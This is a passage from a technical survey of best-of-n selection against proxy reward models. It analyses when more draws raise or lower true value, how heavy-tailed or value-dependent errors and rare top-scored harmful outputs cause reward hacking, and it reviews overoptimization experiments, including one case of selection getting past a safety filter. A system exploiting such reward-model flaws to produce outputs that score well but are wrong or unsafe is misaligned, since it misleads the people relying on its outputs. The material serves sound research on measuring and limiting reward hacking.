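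*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) compares KL with total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs, and concludes that total variation is much worse. A finite KL divergence at least rules out outputs that the generator never writes, because their log ratio would be infinite. By Mroueh's formula, best-of-1,000 can have a total variation of 0.992 from the generator, and a limit loose enough to permit that would also let a model put 99% of its probability on outputs that the generator never writes.

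Both the likelihood ratio and the KL divergence measure distance from the generator, so neither helps if the generator often produces the unwanted output. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the likelihood-ratio condition for copyright and still enable verbatim copying. Vyas and colleagues note that the condition offers no protection when a user pastes in a protected text and asks for it back, because even the safe model will probably repeat it.

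Cohen and colleagues raise a related problem with models trained to imitate people. In an unfamiliar situation, a cautious imitator can't rule out actions that the people would never take, so it must give them some probability, which reinforcement learning can then amplify. For an idealized imitator, they prove that a model can earn nearly the highest possible reward while staying at a modest KL divergence from the imitator, however safely the people behaved. Best-of-n selection can multiply the probability of such an action by at most n. But p is the action's probability under the imitator, so evidence that people almost never take the action isn't enough to show that p is small.

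## Working out whether the true value rises or falls with n

The likelihood ratio and the KL divergence measure how far selection moves the output distribution, but not whether the selected outputs are better. That depends on how true value varies with the proxy score.

In the simplest case, the score is the true value plus an independent error, and both are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, so the best of 1,000 draws scores 3.24 × √2, or 4.6, on average. True value and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that score on average, which puts the winner's expected true value 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting by true value itself would need only about 56 draws to do as well.

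For any Gaussian true value and independent Gaussian error, the winner's average true value, in standard deviations, is the expected maximum multiplied by the correlation between score and true value. The correlation here is 0.71. If the error's standard deviation were three times that of the true value, the correlation would be 0.32, and the winner of 1,000 draws would average 1.02, about the same as the best of four draws ranked by a perfect score.

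This effect, regressional Goodhart, can waste most of the draws. But the correlation is fixed and positive and the expected maximum keeps growing, so the expected true value rises whenever n increases. It can fall only if score and true value are related in some other way.

### True value at each score quantile

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, simplify the general problem by replacing each proxy score with its quantile. Gui and colleagues build on this approach. Let Q(u) be the average true value of the outputs at score quantile u. Then

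expected true value of the winner = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

The weight n·u^(n−1) is the density of the winner's quantile, so this is the earlier formula for the expected top score, with true value in place of score.

Q also determines the value of one more draw. A new draw changes the result only if it beats the current winner. For any quantile u, the chance that the best of n draws is below u and the next draw is above it is u^n·(1 − u). The expected gain is the sum of the changes in Q over all u, each weighted by this chance. The weight is largest at u = n/(n+1), so the gain from the 101st draw depends mainly on whether Q is rising or falling near the 99th percentile, and the gain from the 10,001st on whether it is doing so near the 99.99th.

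Gui and colleagues derive several consequences:

- If Q never falls, more draws never lower the expected true value.
- If Q rises and then falls, so does the expected true value as n grows. Once an extra draw does harm, every later one does too.
- The expected true value can't change direction more often than Q does.
- As n grows without limit, the expected true value approaches the value of Q at the very top of the ranking.

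Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that the expected true value either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once as n grows. They state it for any bounded true value, which is too broad. Suppose the true value is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 99th percentiles and above the 99.99th, and 0 elsewhere. The expected true value rises from 0.49 at n = 1 to 0.93 at n = 6, falls to 0.05 near n = 460, and then climbs towards 1. Q changes direction more than once here, so the expected true value can too.

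Averaging Q over prompts can also produce several turning points. If Q peaks at a low quantile for easy prompts and at a high quantile for hard ones, the average curve may rise and fall twice, even though each prompt's curve has a single peak.

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways the true value can change as n grows: it can rise steadily, fall from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. For answers that are either correct or incorrect, Yano and colleagues show that going from one draw to two helps if a correct answer outscores an incorrect one more than half the time. At large n, the result depends on whether correct or incorrect answers have the higher top scores. Measuring how often a reward model ranks pairs correctly is therefore enough to predict whether a second draw helps, but not whether later draws do.

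No test at moderate n can rule out a later decline either. The bound in the first section implies that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until n approaches 1/δ. Suppose true value runs from 0 to 1 and someone knows the curve to within 0.01 at every n up to 1,000. A defect in the top hundred-thousandth of scores could still fit every point on that curve, yet at n = 300,000, 95% of winners would come from the defective region.

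### Errors that are independent of true value

A high score can come from a good output with a moderate scoring error or a worse output with a larger one. The shape of the error's upper tail determines which is more likely.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Correct answers have a true value of 1 and incorrect ones have a true value of 0. Each answer's score is its true value plus an independent error. An answer that scores 5 is either correct with an error of 4 or incorrect with an error of 5. The odds that it is correct are the error's probability density at 4 divided by its density at 5.

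- For Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1, the odds are 90 to 1. They keep increasing with the score, because each further unit of error is much rarer than the last.
- For Laplace errors, whose density falls by the same factor with each further unit, the odds are e to 1, or 2.7 to 1, if that factor is e. They stay the same at every score above 1.
- For errors with a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail, the odds are 2.2 to 1. They fall to 1.5 to 1 at a score of 10 and 1.04 to 1 at a score of 100, because an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99.

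The table shows how often best-of-n selection returns a correct answer in each case.

| n | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Student t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 11 | 84% | 73% | 73% |
| 100 | 94% | 73% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 73% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 73% | 54% |

At n = 11, Laplace and Student t errors give nearly the same result, so a test that stops there can't distinguish between them. Beyond that point, more draws neither help nor hurt under Laplace errors, but under Student t errors they lower the success rate back to 50%, the rate for an unselected answer.

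Gui and colleagues prove that these three outcomes hold generally when true value is bounded. With Gaussian errors, the winner's true value approaches the highest possible as n grows. With Laplace errors, it levels off between the generator's average and the highest possible, at a level that depends on the size of the errors. Halving the Laplace errors in the example would raise this plateau from 73% to 88%. With power-law and other heavy-tailed errors, the winner's true value returns to the generator's average.

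The same paper shows that for Student t errors with three degrees of freedom, the advantage over an unselected answer eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so drawing eight times as many answers halves it. The best n is 11, even when the errors are three times as large. With one degree of freedom, which gives a heavier tail, the best n is 5, and with five degrees it is between 22 and 24. Improvement under Gaussian errors can be very slow. If true value is spread evenly up to its maximum, halving the selected answer's distance from that maximum eventually requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

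Gui and colleagues also show that if the logarithm of an independent error's density never curves upward, Q never falls, however true value is distributed. Gaussian and Laplace errors both meet this condition. For any error distribution that doesn't, they show that Q falls somewhere for some pair of possible true values. Even if only one output in 10,000 gets a heavy-tailed, power-law error and the rest get Gaussian ones, true value eventually returns to the average, although little of the decline appears before n is around 10,000.

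*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise uses the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure to distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. The Student t case also blurs the distinction between regressional and extremal Goodhart, because more selection eventually makes the result worse even though the error is noise unrelated to true value.

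### The conditioning theorems

The results for bounded true value don't cover cases where an output can be arbitrarily good. Kwa and colleagues cover these with two theorems about a slightly different procedure, which accepts a random output whose score is at least t. They examine what happens to the accepted output's average true value as t increases without limit.

The procedure is closely related to best-of-n selection. If the second-highest of n scores is t, the highest-scoring sample has the same distribution as a single draw that scored above t. Increasing n therefore amounts to raising the threshold.

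The first theorem covers heavy-tailed errors. It assumes that error and true value are independent and that true value has a finite average. The error must be subexponential, which means roughly that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. The tail of the true value must also be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t, the acceptance threshold. Under these conditions, the average true value of the accepted outputs returns to the generator's average as t grows. Outputs that pass an extreme threshold are by far most likely to do so because of a huge error, and the error's tail is so flat that a slightly higher true value barely improves an output's chance of passing.

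The second theorem covers light-tailed errors, such as Gaussian errors, where each further unit of error is rarer by a growing factor. If true value is independent of the error, has a finite average and has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted outputs grows without limit. The tail of true value can otherwise have any shape. Exponential errors satisfy neither theorem's conditions.

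Selection can lower the average true value below the generator's only if error depends on true value. When the two are independent, an output with a higher true value needs a smaller error to pass the threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass. Heavy-tailed independent errors can still eliminate the entire benefit of selection.

Both theorems concern the tail of the error, which the scores alone may not reveal. If each score in the Student t example were replaced with the Gaussian score of the same rank, the scores would look perfectly Gaussian, but the winners would be the same and the success rate would still fall to 54% at n = 10,000. Kwa and colleagues regard light-tailed scores as a strong indication of light-tailed errors. That holds when the score equals true value plus error on the scale used to measure it, but a reward model's scale may not have this property. Heavy-tailed scores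 can also be harmless. Yano and colleagues note that selection can keep improving if the highest scores come from correct answers.

### Errors that depend on true value

Real errors probably depend on true value. For instance, a reward model trained mostly on sensible answers may give erratic scores to nonsense. Gui and colleagues analyze Gaussian errors whose standard deviation varies with true value, and find that as n grows, the selected outputs come from wherever that standard deviation is largest. If it is largest for the worst outputs, the expected true value of the selected output falls towards the worst possible, well below that of a random draw.

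This happens because spread matters more than the average at extreme scores. For a group of outputs with standard deviation σ, the density at a high score s falls roughly like e^(−s²/(2σ²)). A difference in σ between groups changes the s² term in the exponent, while a difference in true value changes only a term in s. The difference in σ therefore has the larger effect once s is large enough, however large the difference in true value.

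Selection can favor bad options when the size of the error is proportional to the size of the true value. Suppose that possible investments range from a loss of 10 to a gain of 5, and that each forecast has a Gaussian error whose standard deviation is proportional to the size of the true profit or loss. The forecasts are right on average for every investment, but the highest of enough forecasts will almost always belong to an investment that loses nearly 10, because forecasts for the largest losses vary the most.

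Kwa and colleagues give another example in which a light-tailed error averages zero at every level of true value. True value is a standard Gaussian. Outputs with a true value between −1 and 1 get a Gaussian error with standard deviation 2, and all other outputs are scored perfectly. About one output in a billion scores above 6 because its true value is above 6. It is over a million times as likely that an output scores above 6 because it has a true value between −1 and 1 and a large positive error. Selection therefore can't find exceptional outputs, although true value has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value of extreme scorers goes to 0, but it should go to 1, because within the noisy group an output with a higher true value needs a smaller error to reach the same score. The example still shows that selection can fail when the error depends on true value,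 since independent errors of the same size would have let true value grow without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also drop the independence assumption. They report that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when the goal and the discrepancy are both light-tailed. That can't be true of every kind of dependence, because Gui and colleagues analyze a case with a bounded true value and Gaussian errors, both of which are light-tailed, and selection there can end up worse than chance. Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed discrepancy in which optimization eventually lowers true value.

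### When incorrect scores are more spread out

Yano and colleagues study the same effect for answers that are either correct or incorrect. Suppose both groups have Gaussian scores, with a higher mean for correct answers but a larger standard deviation for incorrect ones. Selection helps at first because correct answers score higher on average, but as n grows, the success rate eventually falls toward zero because the highest scores are increasingly likely to come from incorrect answers.

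To estimate when incorrect answers catch up, the paper approximates the top score of each group as its mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. Setting the two top scores equal gives

√(2 ln n) = (difference of means) / (difference of standard deviations),

and therefore

n = exp((difference of means)² / (2 · (difference of standard deviations)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, n is exp(5.56), or about 260. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.2, n is exp(12.5), or about 270,000. Estimates of the standard deviation are rarely precise enough for a formula this sensitive. With 72 incorrect answers and a true standard deviation of 1.2, the estimate has a standard error of 0.1, which is as large as the difference between 0.2 and 0.3.

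Yano and colleagues describe the formula as a rough scale for the crossover, not the exact best n, although they report that it agrees well with the best n in their simulations. In other cases, the formula can be far from the best n. Suppose half the answers are correct, with scores of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the incorrect answers have scores of mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3. This reward model ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one in 73% of pairs.

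| n | Chance that the winner is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 15 | 71% |
| 260 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 57% |
| 2,800 | 51% |

The best n is about 15, not 260. The crossover formula estimates when the top correct and incorrect scores are level, but the success rate starts to fall much earlier, soon after selection reaches the scores where Q turns down. With Gaussian scores, the odds that an answer is correct are highest at a distance above the incorrect mean of

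(difference of means) · σ_w² / (σ_w² − σ_c²),

where σ_w and σ_c are the standard deviations of incorrect and correct answers. In the example, this gives 1.69/0.69, or 2.45. About 5% of outputs score higher than that, so the decline begins at an n of roughly 20 or a little less.

The formula also gives the wrong n for when the two groups' top scores are level, because √(2 ln n) overstates the top score at practical n. The average top scores meet at about n = 2,800. The formula is much further from the best n when the incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.2. It gives n = 270,000, but the success rate peaks at about 78% near n = 100 and has fallen to 62% by n = 270,000.

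### A rare class that scores highest

The errors considered so far have followed smooth distributions, but the worst case for best-of-n selection is a rare class of harmful outputs that the reward model ranks above everything else. Q then rises steadily until the last fraction p of the quantile range, where it drops sharply.

As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that ordinary outputs have standard Gaussian scores equal to their true value. One output in a million is harmful, has a true value of −100, and gets a higher score than any ordinary output. The winner is harmful with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Otherwise its true value averages E(n), the expected maximum of n Gaussian draws. The expected true value is therefore

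(1 − p)^n · E(n) − 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^n).

| n | Average true value of a harmless winner | Chance of a harmful winner | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.01% | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.10% | 3.14 |
| 2,600 | 3.51 | 0.26% | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.0% | 2.82 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 9.5% | −5.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 63% | −61 |

The expected true value peaks near n = 2,600, where the gain and loss from one more draw cancel almost exactly. Another draw raises the expected maximum by about 0.000103. It also has a one-in-a-million chance of replacing a winner worth about 3.5 with one worth −100, which lowers the expected true value by 0.0001035.

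The benefit of selection grows like the square root of log n, while the expected harm grows almost in proportion to n until np approaches 1. Doubling n from 2,600 adds about 0.18 to the value of a harmless winner but increases the expected harm by 0.27. Above about n = 41,000, the selected output is worse on average than an unselected one.

At the peak, only one winner in 385 is harmful. Someone who checked 100 winners would have a 77% chance of seeing no harmful output, and might reasonably conclude that a larger n was safe. The average proxy score would also keep rising as n grew.

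The best n depends mainly on p multiplied by the loss. If a harmful output had a true value of −10,000, the best n would fall from 2,600 to about 40. If the loss stayed at 100 and harmful outputs became ten times rarer, the best n would rise to about 23,000. The assumption that harmful outputs score highest matters just as much. If the reward model scored them like any other output, one winner in a million would be harmful at every n, and the expected harm would stay at 0.0001.

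A low average error doesn't rule out such a class. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026), a learned safety filter rejects some of the n candidates, and a reward model then picks the highest-scoring remaining one. The paper constructs an example with two possible outputs, one of which is unsafe and has probability ε. The filter wrongly accepts the unsafe output, and the reward model overrates it. Both models have no error on the other output, so the root-mean-square error of each is proportional to √ε. When ε is 1 in 10,000, each model's root-mean-square error is only a hundredth of its error on the unsafe output. Yet with 30,000 draws, selection returns the unsafe output 95% of the time.

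Wachi and colleagues also prove that the chance of an unsafe winner approaches 1 as n grows if, among outputs that pass the filter, the unsafe ones have a sufficiently heavier upper tail of reward scores. This holds however few unsafe outputs the filter lets through, and even if some safe outputs score higher than some unsafe ones.

A better filter lowers p. If it rejects 99 of every 100 harmful outputs, they appear among the candidates a hundredth as often, so the user can draw about a hundred times as many candidates for the same risk. The filter's average accuracy matters less than whether it rejects the harmful outputs that the reward model ranks highest.

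### What this means for extremal Goodhart

One-shot selection protects against harmful classes whose probability is far below 1/n. If the generator produces outputs from a class with probability one in a billion, selection at n = 1,000 returns one at most once in a million answers, even if the reward model always ranks that class first. The user doesn't need to know what the class is or why the reward model fails on it.

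Best-of-n offers little protection against classes of outputs with probability above 1/n. These usually appear among the n draws, so the result depends on how the reward model ranks them.

A harmful class's rarity may not be enough protection if the loss is large. If the class scores highest, it lowers the average true value by about np times the loss, so a loss of 1/(np) standard deviations cancels one standard deviation of benefit. For n = 1,000 and p = one in a million, that is 1,000 standard deviations. A small chance of returning the output isn't reassuring enough if the harm is worse than that or can't be reversed.

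The slow growth of the top score does not show that best-of-n selection is safe at every practical n. Going from a thousand draws to a million raises the expected maximum of Gaussian scores by only 1.6 standard deviations, which may seem too little to reach a catastrophic region. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) answers a similar argument based on the KL divergence of best-of-n selection, which never exceeds ln n. Wahi writes that "a logarithm that grows slowly is not a constant", so the bound is a real limit for any fixed number of draws but rises with n.

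A stronger reply is that the size of the top score doesn't determine the risk. The same increase from a thousand draws to a million raises the chance of returning an output from a top-ranked class with p = one in a million from 0.1% to 63%. Slow growth in the top score helps only if the reward model fails at scores that very few outputs reach. The fraction of outputs that reach them is p, so slow growth gives no protection beyond that of a small p.

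Wahi likewise concludes that the reach of best-of-n selection depends on the probability of the exploit under the generator and on the number of draws. He adds that distance from the generator is a poor measure of danger, because a method can move far in directions where the scores stay accurate, or do harm with a small shift towards an already fairly common exploit.

Because the protection depends on p, it can disappear when the generator changes. Wahi points out that updating a model's weights can make common a behaviour that was almost impossible to sample before. A language model usually gives every possible text some positive probability, so the update only has to raise a probability that is already above zero. A new prompt or a different sampling temperature can also change p. If the harmful class in the illustration went from one output in a million to one in a thousand, best-of-2,600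 selection would return a harmful output 93% of the time instead of 0.26%, with the same reward model and the same n.

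## What experiments found when n was raised

In theory, true value can rise, level off or fall as n grows, so only measurements can show what happens with actual reward models. Paying people to judge tens of thousands of outputs is expensive, so some researchers use tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Others use a gold reward model in place of human judges, though it can itself be wrong.

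In an early experiment, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a language model to score solutions to school mathematics problems and used the scores to pick one of many sampled solutions. With their 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy, checked against the correct answers, rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell. They suggested that a larger search is more likely to find wrong solutions that fool the verifier.

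### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues measured the decline more systematically in 2022. Their main generator was a 1.2-billion-parameter language model that answered a broad range of written instructions. The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labelled the better answer in each of 90,000 pairs, and the researchers used these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-n selection on each proxy's scores and scored the winners with the gold model. They set the generator's average gold score to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

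As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curves fit

gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. Only then did they run the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence than a curve fitted to finished data.

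Results varied a lot between prompts, which the averages don't show. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. By n = 100, the winner was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored this wrong answer above the correct one, so a rising gold score doesn't guarantee better answers.

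Gao and colleagues interpret α and β using the kinds of Goodhart's law described earlier. The proxy score also rises roughly in proportion to d, but with a slope greater than α, and they attribute the difference to regressional Goodhart. They expect β to come mostly from extremal Goodhart, as selection moves towards answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. In their experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy model got larger, which they interpret to mean that larger reward models are more robust.

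The reading of β is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The argument for it is that Gaussian noise alone could not make the gold score fall, so something else must be responsible. But heavy-tailed errors that are independent of true value could also make it fall, as the previous section showed. Such errors can only bring the average back down to the generator's level, so a drop below that level would be better evidence that the proxy fails on particular kinds of answer.

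### From the fitted curve to a number of draws

The gold score d(α − βd) has slope α − 2βd, so it is highest at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). α/(2β) is the position of the peak, although one of the paper's captions gives it as the maximum score. The KL divergence at the peak is d², or α²/(4β²). Since the divergence of best-of-n is about ln n − 1, the best n is about e^(1 + α²/(4β²)).

Gao and colleagues plot α and β but don't give their values, so the table uses invented values of β and sets α to 1. If the gold scores for each prompt were Gaussian with standard deviation 1, an α of 1 would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.7 between proxy and gold scores.

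| β | d at the peak | KL at the peak, in nats | n at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 150 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 0.167 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 22,000 | 1.50 |

Lowering β by a third multiplies the best n by about 150, because the exponent contains the square of α/β. This sensitivity also makes the best n hard to estimate. In the last row, raising α/β by 10% would move the peak from 22,000 to about 146,000 draws.

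The curve is flat near its peak. At half the d at which it peaks, the gold score is already 75% of its maximum, and in the last row reaching that point takes only 25 draws. The decline past the peak is also gradual. In the first row, the gold score at n = 60,000 is still 0.66, two thirds of its peak.

The formula can't hold at every n, because it falls without limit as n grows, while the average gold score can't drop below the score of the worst possible answer. It describes the scores over the range of n that the experiment covered and perhaps a little beyond.

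### What changed the curve

Gao and colleagues also tested a generator with 6 billion parameters. It gained less from selection than the smaller one because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is weak evidence that the best n depends more on the reward model than on the generator, since they tested only two generator sizes.

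More training data for the proxy raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Proxies of every size judged answers little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and all of them improved with more data beyond that point.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again. Its gold score followed a different curve with its own constants, d(α − β ln d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The divergence at which best-of-n starts to lower the gold score is therefore a poor guide to when reinforcement learning will. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of the KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

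The main weakness of the design is that the gold model and the proxies share an architecture and may share mistakes. The experiment treats the gold model's scores as true value, so it can miss harm that a person would notice if both models make the same mistake. Gao and colleagues cite this correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real settings.

### How the reward model's training data limits the gain

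The formula d(α − βd) contains no term for the amount of data behind the proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026, adds one. If gold scores are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the earlier ceiling on the gain is σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence. The paper proves a second ceiling that depends on M, the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data:

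gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here p is the fraction of all possible responses that could serve as answers to a given prompt. The second ceiling follows in four steps:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses.
2. On average, at most 2pM of these could answer the prompt in question.
3. The model treats the gold scores of different responses as independent. The data therefore reveal nothing about a response that was never compared, and choosing one gains nothing on average.
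4. The gain can't exceed the expected maximum over the compared responses that fit the prompt. The argument that gave √(2 ln n) for n draws now gives σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

The user is in effect choosing among about 2pM candidates, however many the generator writes. If p is 1%, the second ceiling is 2.3 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 4.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by a factor of only 1.8. It becomes the lower of the two ceilings at about n = 34 in the first case and about n = 16,000 in the second.

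The paper also shows that a well-designed set of comparisons can come within a factor of about √2 of this ceiling when K and the amount of relevant data are large. It recommends letting the KL divergence grow in step with ln(pM) and warns that faster growth risks overoptimization. However, the theorem only limits how large the gain can be and does not show that the gain eventually falls. In the paper's construction, the proxy score is the expected gold score given the data, so a larger K can never lower the expected gain. The expected gain can fall only if the reward model uses its data less well than this proxy does.

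To test the formula, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The generator wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 training prompts, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in total. The test used 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each. This was also the largest n, and it corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats from the generator. For each of ten data sizes, the researchers recorded the highest average gold score at any n they tried.

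These peak scores rose roughly in line with the square root of ln M for all three proxy sizes. For the 1.7-billion and 4-billion proxies trained on noise-free labels, the square-root curve predicted the results significantly better than a curve in ln M. For the smallest proxy, neither curve was significantly better, and with noisy labels ln M fit slightly better. The practical difference is small, because going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would add about 30% of the gain observed between 600 and 300,000 under the square-root curve, and 37% under the ln M curve.

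The fit is better evidence for the shape of the second ceiling than for the explanation of it. The test prompts were new, so probably hardly any of their responses appeared in the training comparisons. If the model were literally true, the proxy would have no information about them. Real reward models generalize from features that responses share, and p represents this generalization only crudely.

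The experiment increased the number of comparisons, M, by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest data set covered just two prompts. Part of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. The fits use the height of each peak, so they don't test how the best n should grow with M.

### Checked answers: mathematics and code

Two papers from October 2026 use tasks whose answers a computer can check, which removes the doubt about the gold model. Gui and colleagues first ran simulations, where they could control the reward model's errors. They tested all 162 combinations of three distributions of true value, nine types of error and six levels of correlation between score and true value, with n up to 512.

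In these simulations, average true value fell after a peak in 24 of the 54 cases with evenly spread true value, rose throughout in 20, and levelled off or gave an unclear result in ten. All 24 declines occurred with the four most heavy-tailed error distributions, which produced a decline at every level of correlation. In a further 12 cases, the size of Gaussian errors depended on true value, and selection did worse than a random draw in the most extreme of these. In one of the cases that declined, the reward model still had a rank accuracy of 83%.

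In the first test on real answers, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems and 500 harder ones, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models received both question and answer, none of the eight accuracy curves (one per reward model and problem set) had a statistically clear decline up to n = 256.

One reward model, Tulu-3 8B, failed on the harder problems when it received only the answer. The number of draws at which accuracy peaked fell from 64 to 4. Gui and colleagues then tested whether the missing question was the cause.

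| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Rank accuracy | n with the highest accuracy | Fall from there to n = 256, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only | 58% | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Masked question and answer | 70% | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |

The answer-only input also changed the chat format, unlike the inputs with masked or wrong questions. Hiding the question without changing the format caused no clear decline, so the format change probably contributed to the failure. The original peak at n = 64 is also uncertain, because the fall after it could easily be chance. Still, the experiment shows that changing how answers are fed to a reward model can make a safe n harmful, even with the same generator and answers.

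The second test used PPE, a public collection with 32 answers per prompt from four language models. It covers mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and short programming problems. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on all five tasks, for a total of 65 combinations. In six of them, all involving programming, the top eighth of answers by score were correct less often than average.

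Raising n clearly hurt accuracy with four of the six reward models. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by n = 32. With the other three, accuracy fell from the start, by 16.5 points for Starling-7B, 17.1 for InternLM2-7B and 7.6 for Nemotron-340B. Errors that are independent of correctness can't push accuracy below that of an unselected answer, so these three models must score some kinds of wrong program too highly. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent the problem.

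### Thousands of draws with real scores

Yano and colleagues tested much larger values of n, using the sets of 10,000 answers per problem that Brown and colleagues had published. These sets covered 2,878 problem-generator pairs in mathematics, formal proofs and programming. The researchers scored every answer with six recent reward models. For each n, they simulated 1,000 rounds of selection and measured how often the selected answer was correct.

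The table gives results for four of the reward models. The last three columns cover only cases that Yano and colleagues classify as reward hacking.

| Reward model | All, n = 32 | All, n = 512 | All, n = 8,192 | Hacking cases, n = 32 | Hacking cases, n = 512 | Hacking cases, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 35.5% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 26.1% | 17.9% |
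| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 37.3% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 17.4% | 5.7% |

Overall accuracy was still rising slowly at n = 8,192. Raising n from 32 to 8,192 added 6.0 percentage points for the best of the four reward models and 2.8 for the worst. In the hacking cases, however, accuracy changed little up to n = 512 and then fell sharply. Average accuracy over all problems can therefore keep rising while selection lowers accuracy on some of them.

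That fall may be overstated. A batch of 8,192 answers from a pool of 10,000 contains the pool's top-scoring answer more than half the time, so the result at that n depends largely on one answer per problem. If a problem counts as a hacking case because accuracy was low at the largest n, its top-scoring answer was probably wrong, perhaps by bad luck. Some of the fall would then come from how the cases were picked. Testing the same problems with a fresh pool of answers would show how much of it is real.

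Yano and colleagues also compared the score distributions with their theory. In 71% of problem instances, correct answers had the higher average score but incorrect answers had the larger spread. When scores are Gaussian, this combination eventually makes selection fail as n grows. They take this pattern as a sign that reward hacking may be common in practice.

That share probably overstates the danger. When six reward models scored Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to school mathematics problems, the scores of incorrect answers were skewed towards low values for all six. Wrong answers with very low scores increase the spread but are never selected, so only the spread among the top scores matters, and a Gaussian fitted to all the scores can misjudge it. When Skywork Qwen3-1.7B scored Pythia-12B's answers to mathematics problems, only 23% of the distributions of incorrect answers' scores passed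 a goodness-of-fit test for a Gaussian.

Even where incorrect answers have the heavier upper tail, the decline may start at an n too large to matter. Simulations with Gaussian scores produced the four patterns that the theory predicts, including a rise followed by a fall. The evidence from real scores is less direct.

### Why the 2022 curves turned down and most later ones did not

The range of n explains part of the difference. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 draws, while Gui and colleagues stopped at 32 or 256 in their tests on real answers. But range can't explain all of it, because overall accuracy was still rising at 8,192 draws in the experiments by Yano and colleagues.

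The reward models also differed. The 2022 proxies had as few as 3 million parameters and learned from at most 90,000 comparisons, while most of the 2026 reward models have over a billion parameters. If β continues to fall as reward models improve, the peak quickly moves to much larger n. In the earlier table, cutting β by a third moved the peak from 150 draws to 22,000.

Third, the studies define success differently. A gold model gives a correct answer a lower score if it is bloated or badly explained, whereas a correctness check scores all correct answers the same. If a reward model gives long answers higher scores, selection could make correct solutions steadily longer without changing measured accuracy. The 2026 results on checked answers therefore don't show that overall quality kept rising.

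None of these experiments varied the range of n, the reward model and the measure of success one at a time, so nobody can yet say how much each contributed. But the failures on programming problems rule out the idea that recent experiments all used reward models too good to fail.

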